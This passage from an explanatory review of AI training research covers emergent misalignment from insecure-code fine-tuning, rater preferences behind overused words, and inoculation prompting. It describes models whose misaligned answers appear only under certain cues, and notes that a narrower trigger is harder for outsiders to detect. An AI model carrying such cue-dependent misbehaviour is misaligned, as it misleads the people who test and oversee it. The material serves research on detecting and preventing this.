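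In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure computer code with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. When a system message asked only for the answer to be formatted as a Python string, the rate was 25.0% with 90% insecure code and 22.3% with 20%. An outsider who deleted the message and saw the misbehaviour disappear might blame the message, although the model had learned to misbehave from the code. Code-related cues could still bring out misaligned answers in models trained first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 harmless conversations.

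Changing the training data can also give confusing results. On average, more insecure code in the training data led to more misaligned answers under the Python instruction. But on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and then fell, a pattern that held across six training runs at each of three shares. A developer who removed half the suspect data and tested only one question might see the behaviour become more common and wrongly conclude that the data didn't cause it.

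### Would raters favour the overused words?

Outsiders can't inspect a company's rewards, but they can recruit people to do similar rating work. Juzek and Ward (2025) did this in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* to find out why chatbots overuse words such as "delve".

They first looked for words that became more common with later training. They took 9,853 abstracts published in 2020 from PubMed, a database of medical research, and gave the first half of each to the base and trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B to continue. "Nuanced" occurred 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times per million in the trained model's. The base model wrote only 2.3 million words, so that rate represents just one or two occurrences. The increase is clearly large, but the exact figure of over 8,000% is unreliable. "Radar" also became about 27 times more common, because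 several abstracts were about radar and only the trained model used the word in its continuations.

The trained model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did. It also used 813 of them significantly more often than human writers did in the real second halves of the abstracts.

This comparison covers all of Llama's later training together. To examine human preferences separately, Juzek and Ward had the trained model write hundreds of versions of 50 abstracts. They chose 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version containing many of the favoured words and one containing few. They then asked 400 people in countries of the Global South, where technology companies often hire raters, which version they preferred. In the 4,039 ratings left after careless participants were excluded, people preferred the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time, a small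 but statistically significant majority.

The formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty gives a rough estimate of the effect such a small preference could have. Under a common assumption about reward models, the difference in reward equals the natural logarithm of the odds of preference, about 0.096 here. With β at 0.1, training would multiply the odds of the word-rich version by about 2.6. With β at 0.02, it would multiply them by about 120. The use of "nuanced" increased more than 80-fold, even though the preference was for a whole abstract containing many such words. Preferences of this size could account for the overuse if the penalty was weak, but otherwise something else in the training must have contributed.

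"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, also fits the explanation badly, because these raters seem to have disliked it. They chose the word-rich version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stuck out and put people off, but they want more data before drawing a conclusion.

The word-rich versions may also have differed in other ways, such as sentence structure, although the pairs showed no clear pattern on inspection. The experiment supports the idea that human feedback would favour many of these words. But Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on the ratings, so it is unknown whether the words would become rare again without that preference.

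### Inoculation prompting

Some researchers do retrain models, and use prompts to control what the models learn. In inoculation prompting, they add a prompt asking for an unwanted trait to the training examples, then test the model without the prompt.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with school maths problems whose answers are in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers learns both habits. But if every training example begins with the system message "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answers other questions in English, still often in capitals. If the system message is instead an instruction to use capitals, the model later answers in Spanish, almost never in capitals.

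Their proposed explanation is that the prompt makes the trait less surprising. Training on demonstrations changes the weights to lower the surprisal of the demonstrated text. Suppose, as an invented example, that the choice of Spanish adds 60 bits to an answer's surprisal without the prompt and 5 bits with it. Without the prompt, training could reduce surprisal by up to 60 bits by making the model write Spanish in general. With the prompt, it could reduce it by only 5, so there is much less pressure on the weights to change.

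The probabilities during training fit this account. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in the same way and repeatedly measured the probabilities of ten short responses in a neutral context. When the training prompt asked for Spanish, English responses in capitals soon became almost certain, while the probability of Spanish responses without capitals quickly levelled off.

They also taught the model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. After that, "You are Bob." worked about as well against Spanish as the direct instruction, but "You are Alice." had a weaker effect against capitals. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found that prompts that elicited an unwanted behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing the model from learning it. Both results suggest that the method works because of how the model already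 responds to the prompt.

The prompt doesn't have to describe the training data exactly. Tan and colleagues used "You are a malicious, evil assistant" as the training prompt for three different datasets and greatly reduced the emergent misalignment they caused, even though one dataset contained only unpopular tastes in art, music and literature.

### How a fixed prompt confounds the result

The main objection to these experiments is that if the same sentence opens every training example, the model may learn to behave as the examples do mainly when that sentence is present. If so, everything the model learned will look weaker in a test without the sentence, whatever the sentence says. This mismatch between training and testing could explain some of the apparent inoculation.

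One control is to train with a fixed prompt unrelated to the trait. Tan and colleagues did this with insecure code. A meaningless trigger string did not prevent emergent misalignment, and neither did a prompt that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention errors in the code. A fixed prompt was therefore not enough by itself in that experiment. But when they inoculated GPT-4.1 against Spanish, the model also learned to use capitals less well, as the objection would predict. They couldn't explain this, and it didn't happen with Qwen.

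Researchers can also reword the prompt from one training example to the next. If the wanted trait then reappears in testing, the fixed wording was probably part of why it was missing. The unwanted trait may come back too, either because the model no longer ties it to one sentence or because varied prompts inoculate less well, and these two causes are hard to separate.

Inoculation can also leave an unwanted trait in place but make it depend on a cue. Tan and colleagues found that the system message "You write secure code" could still bring out broad misbehaviour in a model they had inoculated against it. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with harmless prompts similar in form to the training prompt, including some with the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker, but did not disappear, when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. *Hidden-State Similarity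 Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that restore the behaviour most strongly also produce internal activations closer to those of the inoculation prompt, which may be why they restore it.

Deleting the prompt would therefore be a misleading test for such a model. The misbehaviour would stop, which looks like conditioning, although the model had learned it in training. The analyst can avoid this mistake by giving the same prompts to the model from before that training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports such a check on a model before it was trained on examples of risky advice. The check compared a default prompt with three that contained cues such as "You are an AI assistant in quarantine mode." All four gave the same misalignment rates, 0% on one set of questions and 2% on another. After the training, prompts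 with the cues brought out misaligned behaviour, so the cues could not have produced it by themselves.

Sometimes a prompt has an effect even before training, and the analyst has to correct for it. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) defines a measure of trigger strength that makes this correction. In one of its experiments, certain prompts made the model's writing more poetic before fine-tuning, and inoculation made it only slightly more so. Without the measurement from before fine-tuning, an analyst could easily have mistaken most of that poetic style for a learned trigger.

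A more recent paper, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), proposes varying the prompts on the harmless training examples. Examples that show the unwanted trait keep the fixed inoculation prompt, while the harmless ones get many different prompts, including neutral instructions, unrelated statements and requests for the opposite behaviour. The model is thus trained on many contexts in which the trait does not appear, and the paper reports that this narrows the range of prompts that trigger it. A narrower trigger should make the trait appear by accident less often in ordinary use, but it would also be harder for an outsider to find by sampling.
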